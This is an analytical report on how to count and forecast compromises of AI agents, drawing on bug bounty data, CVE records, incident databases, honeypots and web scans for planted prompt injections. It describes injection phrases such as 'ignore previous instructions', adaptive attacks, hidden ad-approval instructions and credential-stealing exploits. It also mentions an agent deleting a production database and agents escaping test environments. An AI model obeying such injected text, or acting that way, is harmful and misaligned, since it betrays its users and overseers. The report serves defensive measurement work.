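Submissions to curl at least doubled in 2025 while confirmed flaws probably fell, so a forecast based on submissions would have got the direction wrong that year. Someone who then learned to ignore submissions as junk would have missed the rise in 2026. Asked what curl had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Removing the reward doesn't seem to have had much lasting effect. Reports dried up in February, but the project switched platforms at the same time, so the effect of the money alone is unclear.

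HackerOne told Stenberg that the number of reports to comparable open-source programmes, such as Ruby and Node, had stayed flat or fallen slightly in the year before the curl bounty closed. Wordfence is a security company that pays for reports of flaws in WordPress software. Its *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) reports that the share of submissions whose authors declared some use of AI rose from 16% in late November 2025 to about 66% in spring 2026. Some researchers who used AI may not have declared it.

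Several companies then changed their rules, which makes it harder for a forecaster to compare reports from before and after the changes. GitHub split its programme into public and private schemes in July 2026 (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Apple limited open reports in August after unvalidated AI findings had filled its review queue (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*). In October, Google stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through its open-source rewards programme (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*; Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs*). Google had complained in March of a surge in reports that included hallucinated bugs.

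The curl project closed to all vulnerability reports throughout July. Stenberg (2026) received one by private email and ignored it. The zero for that month therefore reflects only the closure. Stenberg also expected more duplicates than usual in August, since people who had found the same flaw during the break would all report it at once. On 26 October the project started handling low- and medium-severity flaws in public, which makes its record easier to study but changes the series again.

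Many of the vulnerabilities that AI tools find are real. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (Lee, Kim and Zhang, 2026) describes SLYP, an agent that looks for flaws in Windows components without access to their source code. SLYP found all 64 vulnerable functions in a test set, against 61 for OpenAI's Codex, 49 for Anthropic's Claude Code and at most 35 for the best conventional analyser. It then found 39 previously unknown vulnerabilities, for which Microsoft paid $203,000, or about $5,200 each. Only 23 of these had CVE identifiers when the paper appeared, so a count of CVE records would have missed the other 16 that the bounty programme had received.

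Elsewhere the yield has been lower. Anthropic's OSS-Scanner reported 45 flaws in curl. According to daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), the curl team judged that five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs and one had the problem backwards. Security Boulevard's *Bionic Hackbots Rise, Powerful Partners to Humans* (2025) gives HackerOne's figures for autonomous agents in 2025 as 560 valid reports and a validity rate of 49%. Validity rates are hard to compare across programmes, because programmes differ in what they count as a vulnerability and some platforms have automated the judging. HackenProof, another bounty platform, now triages 70% of submissions without a human, according to CoinLab's *Bug bounty platforms use AI to triage a flood of AI-made reports* (2026).

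The duplicate rate has probably lost the most reliability as a signal. In *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* (Sprague, 2026), HackerOne's chief executive argues that hunters who all use the same models share the same blind spots. Sprague has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is sound. Two hunters who give the same code to the same model are hardly independent, so a high share of duplicates may mean only that the model has found all the flaws it can. A forecaster who assumed independence would conclude that few flaws remained, when a newer model might find hundreds. Something like this happened at curl, where AI tools led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in less than a year and reports of new vulnerabilities kept coming.

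Bounty prices have started to change too. Sprague told Zorz that companies now have less reason to pay for routine flaws that automated tools find easily. Total payouts on HackerOne still rose by 26% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. It would be useful to know if prices for routine flaws were falling, because attackers can buy the same tools.

### More flaws, more hunters or cheaper hunting?

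Valid reports can increase because software has more flaws, because more people are looking for them, or because tools make them easier to find. Each cause would show up differently in the bug bounty platforms' data.

| Cause | Valid reports per hunter | Share of duplicates | Age of the flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| More flaws | Up | Down | Mostly recent |
| More hunters | Level or down | Up | Mixed |
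| Cheaper hunting | Up | Up, if tools are shared | Many old ones |

The age of the flaws would separate the first cause from the third better than price. Price would not separate them, because flaws become cheaper to find in both cases. If careless new code were behind the rise, hunters would mostly find recent mistakes, whereas a better tool would also find mistakes that people have overlooked for a decade. Some of the data for this test already exist. For example, each curl advisory gives the range of affected versions, according to daniel.haxx.se.

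The curl project is a useful control because its stock of flaws is very unlikely to have grown fourfold between 2024 and 2026. It is nearly thirty years old, and its maintainers have spent the past year fixing hundreds of bugs. Most of the rise in confirmed reports must therefore have come from the search for flaws rather than from new flaws. HackerOne's AI figures can also be explained without a rise in flaws. After allowing for the doubling of programmes, valid AI reports grew by about 27% a year, close to the 26% growth in payouts for flaws of every kind. The match is only suggestive, since the first figure is for reports and the second for dollars, but it gives no sign that AI products are becoming more vulnerable than other software.

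The age test works poorly for agent products because year-old software has no old flaws to find. Running the same scanner with the same budget on every release would be a better measure, because the result would not depend on the number of hunters or the quality of their tools. Companies could also publish the number of active hunters and the share of duplicate reports for each programme without revealing any unfixed flaws.

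The number of unfixed flaws may matter more for compromises than any of this. HackerOne reports that the number of valid reports still open rose 131% between 2024 and 2026, even though companies cut their average time to fix a flaw from 135 days to 62. An attacker with the same AI tools as the bug hunters has a fair chance of finding flaws that a company knows about but hasn't fixed.

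## What do incident databases and attack monitoring record?

Incident databases record events rather than the flaws described in CVE records and bug bounty reports. Most of them collect every kind of harm from AI, and agent compromises are a small and poorly labeled part, which makes them hard to count. Researchers who monitor attacks don't rely on victims' reports. They set up decoys or scan the web and count what they find, which gives them data on many attempted attacks but almost none on the outcomes.

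### Who enters cases, and what qualifies

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is the best-known public collection of AI incidents. Anyone can submit a case, and its operators encourage people to do so even when they doubt that it qualifies. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives editors five questions for deciding which cases to include: whether there was a specific event, whether an AI system is identifiable, whether the AI helped to cause the event, whether there was harm or credible near harm, and whether the evidence is adequate. One source that supports the essential facts is enough. The editors record allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

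A flaw or a demonstration that nobody has exploited normally counts as an "issue", not an incident. A failed attack can count as near harm, but only if a real target was in danger and something other than the system's own safeguards prevented the damage.

The causal test excludes many attacks on agents, because it counts only harm that probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI. Atherton and McGregor leave out a leak from a company's AI programme if ordinary access controls were to blame. A break-in at a Langflow server through a missing login check would probably fail this test too, although it is an agent compromise. The KEV catalogue does cover Langflow, but it omits anything without a CVE identifier. A forecaster needs both sources and should expect little overlap between them.

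The database also covers deepfake fraud, robotaxi collisions and invented citations in court filings. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) put its size at over 750 incidents, drawn from more than 3,000 reports. Arslan (2026), in *AI Agent Vulnerability with 192 Real-life Incidents*, put it at more than 1,500 incidents.

Incidents involving AI agents are hard to identify. Version 2 of the editors' guide, dated 1 October 2026, expanded the vocabulary for AI agent systems and reserves the agent label for systems that took consequential actions in several steps. Editors do not have to label old records, so a search by label could show a jump in agent incidents in late 2026 that comes partly from the new vocabulary.

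The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, builds its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor from news articles. Software finds articles about harm from AI and groups those about the same event. The monitor therefore holds thousands of entries, but it is unlikely to include an attack that no journalist covers. It separates incidents, in which harm occurred, from hazards, in which harm could have occurred.

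MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, runs the ATLAS catalogue, which describes methods of attacking AI systems and illustrates them with several dozen case studies. ATLAS labels each case study as a real incident or an exercise staged by researchers. MITRE's AI Incident Sharing scheme, which began in 2024, takes confidential reports from organisations and passes anonymised versions to other participants. The scheme may hold better data on agent compromises than any public source, but outsiders cannot count its cases.

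The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a volunteer project, catalogues weaknesses that testers find in AI models and systems. Its entries resemble CVE records more than incident reports, so they add little to a count of compromises.

### Why the totals range from dozens to over 7,000

Trackers that specialise in agents use "agent" and "incident" loosely. For example, Arslan combined security advisories, a list from the security project OWASP and the AI Incident Database (AIID), filtered them by keyword and reviewed the results by hand. The resulting 192 incidents include Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users steered into racist posts in 2016, and the largest category is defamation and fabrication.

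Arslan's security category, too, includes cases that were not attacks. Five of the cases that illustrate its subcategories involve real products. One is a compromise in which attackers got a backdoored release of the coding agent Cline to its users. Two are flaws that researchers demonstrated, one is a hiring system with a weak password, and one is a Replit agent that deleted a production database with no attacker involved.

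Forecasters should separate the catalogue's categories before fitting a trend, because security exploits rose while the total fell. The catalogue has 104 incidents for 2025 and 33 for the first five months of 2026, a fall from 8.7 to 6.6 a month. Security exploits went from 47 to 23 over the same periods, a rise from 3.9 to 4.6 a month. The total fell because Arslan found far fewer safety failures, such as chatbots giving dangerous advice. The keyword filter may also remove some relevant cases. It marks records containing "ransomware" for exclusion, so an agent compromise that ended in a ransom demand could be missing.

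PointGuard AI's tracker has 62 entries for April to September 2026. On a generous reading, seven of them describe real attackers targeting agents or the software that runs them: two in April, four in June and one in September. That is about 14 a year, close to the 12 a year that September's entries alone would suggest, but three of the six months had none. One of the seven, about malware in a widely used AI dependency, probably describes the same attack as a March entry about LiteLLM. PointGuard AI's severity scores don't separate attacks from demonstrations. Two flaws in the coding tool Cursor, with no named victim, score 8.2, while the hijacking of Instagram accounts through Meta's chatbot scores 7.7.

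*GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, an online index with more than 7,000 entries, is at the top of the range. It covers "publicly disclosed" security incidents, and its front page gives no other criterion for inclusion. The table has a column for CVE identifiers and a severity level called "Info", so the index very likely counts flaws as well as attacks. Agent products are accumulating CVE records in the hundreds, so an index that includes flaws can reach thousands of entries without any additional victims.

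| Collection | Who enters cases | What qualifies | Size | Agent compromises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | The public submits, editors decide | Alleged harm or near harm that AI helped cause | Over 1,500 | Some, mixed with accidents and misuse |
| OECD monitor | Software sorts news articles | Harm, or a hazard that could cause it | Thousands | Some, if the press covered them |
| MITRE ATLAS case studies | MITRE and contributors | Real attacks and staged exercises | Dozens | A few |
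| MITRE AI Incident Sharing | Organisations, in confidence | Attacks on AI systems | Not public | Unknown |
| AVID | Volunteers and testers | Weaknesses in AI systems | Not comparable | Few, if any |
| Arslan | An analyst's team, with keyword filters | Exploits, safety failures, data exposure | 192 | Fewer than the security category suggests |
| PointGuard AI | The vendor's staff | Any notable AI security news | 62 in six months | About seven |
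| *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* | A curator | "Publicly disclosed" incidents | Over 7,000 | Unknown |

### One attack and one demonstration in several records

The attack on Meta's account-recovery chatbot had thousands of victims and counts as an incident under the AIID's rules. One of the security examples in the editors' guide is a support chatbot that someone manipulates into transferring control of an account. The attack would normally get one record, however many accounts the attackers took, because editors should not create a separate record for each target in a campaign. The CVE catalogue probably has no entry for it, because the chatbot ran on Meta's own servers.

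In June 2025, researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot read a company's internal files and send them out in response to a single crafted email. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that no customer had been affected.

| Record | Meta account takeovers | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| CVE catalogue | Probably none | One record |
| KEV catalogue | Not eligible without a CVE identifier | None, as there was no known exploitation |
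| AI Incident Database, by its rules | One incident | An issue |
| OECD monitor, by its definitions | An incident | A hazard |
| Arslan's catalogue | Too late, as it ends in May 2026 | An incident, filed as "agent goal hijack" |

The demonstration has a CVE record and appears in a list of "real-life incidents", even though it has no known victim. The attack with thousands of victims counts as one incident at most, and a forecast of CVE records would not include it.

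### What the law requires companies to report

All these collections depend on someone making a case public. Mandatory reporting could fix that, but it is at an early stage. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that AI incident reporting was not yet widespread. A survey by Georgetown University's CSET had found only two organisations that actively collected reports of AI incidents from the public.

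The EU AI Act's Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template, expecting the rules to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation, entered into force on 27 July. According to the revised calendar from the law firm A&O Shearman (2026), much of the work on high-risk systems now falls in 2027 and 2028, so few incident reports are likely before then.

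The Omnibus also changed who receives serious incident reports. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Commission's AI Office will take them and become the only supervisor of systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, including many popular agents. One office would then see cases that might otherwise have gone to different national authorities. The Act does not require anyone to publish individual reports.

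California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. From 2027 the state is to publish a yearly anonymised summary of these incidents. The law lists four kinds: theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control over a model that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that raises such a risk. An ordinary attack on a customer's agent fits none of them. The escape of OpenAI's agents from their test environments in July 2026 is closer to what the law covers than any hijacked chatbot is.

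New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar but sets a 72-hour deadline. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

US cybersecurity law would cover more agent compromises because it applies whether or not AI was involved. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. In July, CISA expected to finalize the rule by September (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026). It missed that date and sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October (Paubox, *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House*, 2026).

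Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the CIRCIA rule was still waiting for review on 10 November. Meanwhile, CISA has added fields to its existing incident reporting form that record the attacker's methods using MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. Those fields could help forecasters if CISA published totals from them.

Only the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires companies to report incidents publicly. Under a 2023 rule, a listed company must file a notice within four business days of deciding that a cyber incident is material, meaning important to investors. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and impact, but need not disclose whether an AI agent was involved, so a forecaster would have to read each filing and often guess.

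| Duty | Who reports | Public output | Would it cover the Meta takeovers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | No individual reports | Only if the chatbot counted as high-risk and the harm as serious |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Yearly report by a state office | Very unlikely |
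| CIRCIA | Critical infrastructure operators | Anonymised summaries | Only if the final rule covers the company and the incident is substantial |
| SEC rule | Companies listed in the US | The filing itself | Only if Meta judged them material |

Notices required by ordinary data-breach laws may well reveal more than any of these five. The laws apply regardless of which technology failed, and some US states, such as Maine, publish the notices with the number of people affected. But the laws cover only personal data, so the theft of source code through a hijacked coding agent may not require a notice.

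### What a honeypot sees

A honeypot has no real users, so nearly everyone who contacts it is scanning or attacking. Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026, *InferD*) ran one for eight weeks between May and July 2026. Their single server imitated 14 services that run or connect AI models and agents, including LiteLLM, OpenClaw and an MCP server. It replied to every request with prepared answers and never ran anything a visitor sent.

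The server received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses. Most visitors only probed the server. About 71% of the addresses sent only one request, and 64% of all requests were for a list of models or the front page. Only 601 requests (2.5%) carried attack code, and all of them went to the imitation LiteLLM and tried to run a program that collects cloud credentials.

The 601 requests came from three addresses, which used two versions of the same program and identified their software with the same unusual label. The second version appeared three days after the first and could collect credentials from more cloud services, so someone was actively developing the program. Hammouchi and Lenzini think the label points to shared tools but does not prove a single operator. The honeypot data could therefore count as 601 attacks, three attackers or perhaps one operator. A forecaster should probably count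 sources or campaigns, because the number of requests depends mostly on how often an attacker's script retries.

The honeypot had no working software to take over, so it could not measure how many such attacks succeed. Hammouchi and Lenzini also planted fake credentials to detect anyone who stole and tried them, but nobody tried them. They present the deployment as a test of the instrument and make no claims about attackers in general, which is appropriate for one server over eight weeks.

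The program was designed to return the stolen credentials inside the normal reply to the attacker's request. A company that watches only for suspicious outgoing connections would miss the theft, so victims may be unlikely to report this kind of attack. Public records also have different rules for attacks on a honeypot. They count as active exploitation for the KEV catalogue, but the AIID would not accept them, because an attack on a decoy causes no real loss.

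### Prompt injections planted on the web

Honeypots mostly catch attacks on servers, so researchers look for prompt injections by searching web pages for text that addresses an AI. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) report the most complete search in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Of the 27,860 matches, 12,075 remained after reviewers removed tutorials, news articles and other pages that only discuss the technique.

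The confirmed injections were on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. Khodayari and colleagues call this a lower bound because they could not detect injections that used unusual wording or most other languages, were inside images, or were shown only to AI agents. At that rate, confirmed injections are rare, though Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the open web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for agents.

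Few of these injections are attempts at compromise. Site operators wrote 80.6% of them, often to protect their content or detect bots, and only 1.8% came from visitors' comments. The most common template is a request for random numbers. In the full dataset of 15,387 injections, which includes 3,312 from two internet-scanning services, about 1,500 are meant to manipulate someone's reputation.

The unit of counting matters as much here as it did for the honeypot. The two scanning services supplied about a fifth of the injections but six times as many hosts as Common Crawl, and a single template accounts for half of all hosts. The scan also found that 65% of the pages had already contained injections a year earlier. It therefore counts injections that have accumulated over time and gives little information about how many attacks begin each month.

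Google comes closer to measuring a trend. Its researchers searched several monthly editions of Common Crawl for known phrases, had the Gemini model sort the matches by intent and checked the results by hand. In April 2026 they reported that detections of malicious content had risen by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate the number would triple in a year. But Google gave no counts, and a rise from 100 to 132 would mean much less than one from 10,000 to 13,200. Most of the matches were pranks, search-engine promotion and attempts to keep AI away. The few attempts to steal data were crude, and attackers had not widely adopted the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

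In March 2026, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a report based on its own monitoring data. The report describes twelve cases and breaks down attackers' aims: 28.6% were to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data and 9.5% to get past automated content checks. It gives no total, so the shares can't be used to calculate a rate.

Unit 42 rates severity by what the attacker wanted, because it can rarely tell which attacks worked. It therefore rates a hidden line telling an AI to delete its database as critical, although Google judged a similar instruction unlikely to succeed. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* has the same limits, and its researchers searched for only a handful of trigger phrases and verified ten examples.

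| Measurement | Sample | Found | Confirmed successes against real agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion addresses, October 2025 | 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages | Not measured |
| Google | Monthly archives of 2–3 billion pages | Malicious detections up 32% in three months | None reported |
| Unit 42 | Its own monitoring data | Twelve described cases | None reported |
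| Forcepoint | Its own monitoring data | Ten verified injections | None reported |

Unit 42 also describes a scam advertisement with 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. The team knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a deployed ad-checking system. This is weak evidence of safety, because the operators who would know of a case have little reason to disclose it.

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections on 13 models in four page formats, for a total of 5,200 runs, asking each model to summarise the page. The models obeyed the injection in 3.9% of runs on plain text, 1.1% on the page's HTML code or on a structured snapshot of the page, and 0.2% on the raw server response. Small models reading plain text obeyed most often, at 8%. The rate for raw responses is low partly because about a quarter of them produced errors, mostly because they were too long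 for the model. Summarising a page is also a much milder test than running an agent that can send mail or spend money.

These rates come from attack text that was not tuned to any particular model. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) measured how much more often injections succeed when an attacker can revise them in response to the agent. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of 1,024 tasks, depending on which of seven agents they targeted. With revisions and up to 64 attempts per task, they succeeded on 30.66% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% against GPT-5.5 and at least 78.81% against each of the other five.

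Real attackers may not get 64 tries or see how the agent responds, so the second set of figures is closer to an upper bound than to a forecast. The most relevant figures for compromises are those for attacks that made the agent change something in an application rather than give a false answer, which were 7.90% for Sonnet 5 and 28.52% for GPT-5.5. Multiplying the number of injections on the web by today's 1% to 4% would assume that attackers never learn to adapt them.

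## How do reporting biases distort the counts?

Any public count of agent compromises depends on how many happen and on how likely each one is to reach the record. Suppose that compromises occur independently at a true average rate of λ a year, and that each has a probability p of appearing in a given database. The number of recorded cases then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, with mean λp:

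P(k reports) = e^(−λp) × (λp)^k / k!

λ and p enter the formula only as a product, so any two pairs with the same product fit the data equally well. Suppose a database records 40 compromises one year and 120 the next.

| Explanation | True events | Reporting probability | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| More attacks | 400 → 1,200 | 10% → 10% | 40 → 120 |
| Better reporting | 400 → 400 | 10% → 30% | 40 → 120 |
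| Some of each | 400 → 693 | 10% → 17.3% | 40 → 120 |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two years' means runs from about 2.1 to 4.3, but this is a ratio of λp, and the counts alone are not enough to separate a change in λ from a change in p. More years of data don't help, because each year has its own p.

Next year's forecast depends on which explanation is right. If attacks tripled, they might triple again and produce 360 reports. If reporting improved from 10% to 30%, it would have to reach 90% for the count to triple again, and after that better reporting could add almost nothing.

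The Poisson model also underestimates noise, because reports often arrive in batches. Empirical Security, a company that models which vulnerabilities attackers will exploit, reports that Microsoft published 1,408 CVE records in one monthly release in 2026, compared with 1,244 in all of 2025. Intervals for CVE counts should therefore be wider than the Poisson formula gives.

### From a flaw to its record

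The classic account of how such counts go wrong is *Buying Into the Bias* (Christey and Martin, 2013), written by the maintainers of two vulnerability databases. It describes four biases that arise between a researcher's choice of product and a database's decision whether to list a flaw. Selection bias affects what researchers examine, and publication bias affects what they publish. Abstraction bias comes from the rules for deciding what counts as one flaw, and measurement bias comes from errors in analysing and scoring it. The probabilities of the steps multiply, so if three steps each become 44% more likely, p roughly triples.

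The first bias comes from what researchers choose to look for and publish. In August 2008, one researcher with a simple method for finding symlink flaws, which abuse file shortcuts, caused a spike that stood out in ten years of data on that type. Starting in 2012, two researchers had a similar effect on the count for a single product. Counts can also fall because researchers stop publishing. One prominent researcher who had published many flaws in industrial control software began keeping them private to give a new business an advantage, and the resulting drop in the count would look like an improvement in security.

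Agent software attracts researchers looking for vulnerabilities to report. One researcher's scans of MCP servers produced 68 advisories in about ten weeks. *Confusing Value with Enumeration* (Schloegel, Klischies et al., 2025) examines how academics use CVE identifiers, which were meant only to name flaws. If a CVE helps a paper look important, researchers have a reason to search agent frameworks that are new, popular and lightly tested.

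AI tools have since increased the amount of searching for flaws. In Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a dataset built from the CVE catalogue, monthly publications rose from 5,649 in April 2026 to 17,223 in November. Anthropic announced its bug-finding model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and by 22 May said it had found more than ten thousand serious bugs, not all of them public. Programmers are very unlikely to have tripled the number of flaws in the world's software in seven months, so most of the rise probably comes from old flaws that people could not easily find before.

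Vendors' policies determine which known flaws get an identifier. In February 2024 the Linux kernel project became a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) and began assigning CVEs to thousands of backported fixes, which are fixes copied into older versions still in use. By Epoch AI's monthly figures, CNAs published about 39,700 records that year, 40% more than the 28,300 in 2023. Every thousand Linux records accounts for about 3.5 percentage points of that growth, although the kernel would have had the same bugs without the records.

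The curl project became a CNA at about the same time, with nearly the opposite effect. Stenberg (2026), in *a CVE dispute*, welcomes the end of "bogus CVEs", since the project now decides which problems deserve an identifier. It has published 57 CVEs since then. An agent vendor that becomes a CNA could raise or lower the count. The framework maintainers who rejected reports of hidden instructions in tool descriptions would probably lower it.

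After the vendor's decision, the CNA's rules determine how many identifiers a set of flaws gets. Christey and Martin point out that one database may assign a single identifier to ten vulnerabilities while another assigns ten. Martin, who blogs as Jericho, gives extreme examples in *VDB Woes* (Jericho, 2026). One CVE identifier from 2006 corresponds to 66 vulnerabilities in another database, while in 2018 the CVE catalogue gave three identifiers to a flaw in a single function of one file. Databases also differ on whether to add a second entry when a first patch turns out to be incomplete.

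The CVE Program may soon tighten its rules on records that bundle several flaws. According to its *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026), the board discussed such records on 2 September and planned a vote on changing "SHOULD" to "MUST" in the rules that call for one identifier per vulnerability. It also planned to review known bundled records and draft penalties for CNAs that disobey, up to removal from the programme. If CNAs comply, the number of records will rise even if the number of flaws doesn't, so forecasters will need to know when the change took effect.

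### Wrong dates and missing records

A CVE record's date is normally the day of publication, and attackers or researchers may have known about the flaw for months by then. Even the publication date can be wrong. MITRE, which runs the CVE catalogue, has acknowledged inaccurate timestamps in 87% of its own recent records (Gooding, 2026: *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*). It plans to retire the responsible system in 2027.

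In the small set of MCP flaws that He and colleagues drew from the catalogue, 14 of the 24 records are dated January 2025, one September 2025, two December 2025 and seven January 2026. Read literally, these dates would mean that more than half of the flaws became public within weeks of the protocol's release. But many source records gave only a year, and the team's software turned each such date into 1 January.

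A comparison of the two Januaries would show disclosures halving. But the monthly average rose about two and a half times, from 1.4 in 2025 (17 over the year) to 3.5 in the first two months of 2026 (seven in total). He and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions by month but still describe January 2026 as a "clear burst". That is risky because their rule would also move any record dated only "2026" to 1 January.

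Some flaws have a CVE identifier but no published record, and the CVE Program calls these "Reserved but Public". Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 of them on 5 October 2026, many with a public advisory and a fix, and some with a working exploit. MITRE's reporting form for such cases, *RBP Reporting*, attributes the gap to a delay in publication by the CNA. Jericho (2021) explains in *The Rundown* that records can also be missing because researchers who get an identifier directly from MITRE often publish the flaw without telling MITRE, which no longer watches public sources closely enough to notice.

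The 1,983 missing records equal less than 3% of the roughly 72,000 published in the first nine months of 2026, but they could matter disproportionately to a forecast of attacks. VulnCheck's *Reserved But Exploited CVEs* lists unpublished identifiers for which there is already an exploit or evidence of real attacks. The 1,983 also exclude flaws that never received an identifier. Jericho (2026) complains in *Shadow, Ghost, and Phantasmawhatever Vulnerabilities* that people who try to count flaws outside the CVE system often define the problem wrongly or search for them badly.

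### Missing and inflated scores

Severity data are also incomplete, because since April 2026 NIST has added scores and product lists to only some CVE records. According to eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges*, it does so for flaws in the KEV catalogue, flaws that affect US federal systems, and flaws in software that a presidential order defines as critical. The Hacker News (2026) reported that NIST moved records still waiting for analysis to a "Not Scheduled" category if their NVD date was before 1 March 2026. These records stay in the database, but without scores or product data unless NIST finds time to add them.

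NVD's scoring coverage was already poor. ITPro's *The CVE system isn't working* cites a study of 1,552 open-source vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025, which found that 64% had no NVD score and the rest waited more than six weeks on average for one.

The new criteria also bias estimates of how often attackers use agent flaws, because NIST now chooses which records to enrich partly by whether attackers have exploited the flaw. Suppose agent software has 1,000 flaws, ten of them exploited. If NIST enriches those ten and 190 others, a forecaster who uses only enriched records will estimate that attackers exploit 5% of flaws, when the true figure is 1%. Flaws in obscure agent frameworks are the most likely to be left out.

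Missing scores can also produce a false trend. In Epoch AI's data, 54% of records published in July 2022 had no usable score, compared with only 1% that December. Over those five months, the number of "critical" flaws rose from 63 to 290, while total records rose by 19%. Part of the increase in critical flaws may be real, but much of it must come from more records being scored. The share without a score was back up to about 9% in November 2026.

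Where severity scores exist, they tend to be too high for poorly described flaws. Christey and Martin note that analysts frequently assume the worst possible impact when scoring a vague disclosure. Researchers often exaggerate severity too, and vendors may understate it, so the average score can change when different people assign the scores, even if the flaws are the same.

### From a compromise to a headline

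Christey and Martin's account covers a flaw only until it enters a database. Counts of compromises also depend on detection, because someone has to notice a compromise before anyone can report it.

Extortionists announce themselves, while a thief who copies an agent's login token has reason to avoid notice. If 100 attacks of each kind happened in a year, and victims detected and reported 80% of the extortion cases and 5% of the thefts, the record would hold 85 cases. Thefts would make up 6% of the record, even though they were half of the attacks. These percentages are made up, but victims probably detect and report few thefts like the ones attempted on the imitation LiteLLM server.

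Better security also improves detection. A company that starts logging what its agents do will find thefts it used to miss, including some from earlier years, so its count rises in the year its defences got better.

The last bias is press interest, which matters most for databases built from news, such as the OECD's monitor. Journalists prefer to cover new kinds of incidents and companies their readers know. An attack on Meta's chatbot with thousands of victims is an obvious story, but the same attack on a regional bank may not be.

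For agent compromises, this bias probably changes direction over time. While the subject is new, even a failed attack can get coverage. Once hijacked agents are common, an editor needs a bigger loss or a more famous victim to run the story. If attacks doubled each year while the chance of coverage halved, the count would stay flat. A spectacular case could send reporters looking for similar ones and push the count up for a few months.

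### Can a forecaster correct for this?

One remedy is to count only records from a fixed set of sources, so that new sources can't raise the total. Epoch AI separates out 21 CNAs (17 large vendors and four open-source organisations), each with at least 50 records since 2020. Counting only their records would remove the effect of the hundreds of CNAs that have joined since 2016.

Using the subset would not hold the sources' behaviour constant, because the 21 include Linux, with its jump in 2024, and Microsoft, with its 1,408 records in a day. A forecaster can drop Linux, but only after learning that its policy changed, and a similar change at another CNA may go unnoticed. The subset also covers agents poorly. It leaves out the makers of Langflow, LiteLLM and n8n, and any list limited to CNAs with a long history will miss the newest products, where much of the growth is likely to be.

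Ratios can remove p without anyone having to know what it is. If agent software and all other software have the same reporting probability, then dividing one count by the other gives

(λ_agent × p) / (λ_other × p) = λ_agent / λ_other.

But p has to be the same in the numerator and the denominator, and it differs between the two in the popular ratio of exploited to disclosed vulnerabilities. Empirical Security found that disclosures more than tripled during 2026 and that the number of exploited vulnerabilities did not rise as fast.

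According to the published totals, the KEV catalogue gained about 5.1 entries for every thousand CVE records in 2025 and 3.1 in the first eleven months of 2026. The ratio fell by about 40% because researchers were finding so many more flaws. KEV additions rose by 32%, so the lower ratio doesn't mean that software became safer.

Agent software's share of the KEV catalogue is a better ratio because one agency applies the same rules to every entry. CISA's notices show one entry for agent software among 245 additions in 2025 and eight among 324 in 2026 by late November, so the share rose from 0.4% to 2.5%. With so few cases, chance is still a possible explanation. If the share had never changed, at least eight of the nine entries would fall in 2026 about 5% of the time. CISA may also have started to pay more attention to AI products, which would change p for agents but not for other software.

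Correcting for reporting delay deals with another problem, which is that the latest months always look too quiet. Epidemiologists do this routinely for disease cases. From older data they work out F(d), the share of eventually reported cases that arrive within d days, and divide the recent count by it:

estimated cases = cases reported so far / F(d).

If 40% of agent compromises reach a database within a month, 12 reports for last month imply about 30 cases, give or take nine from chance alone.

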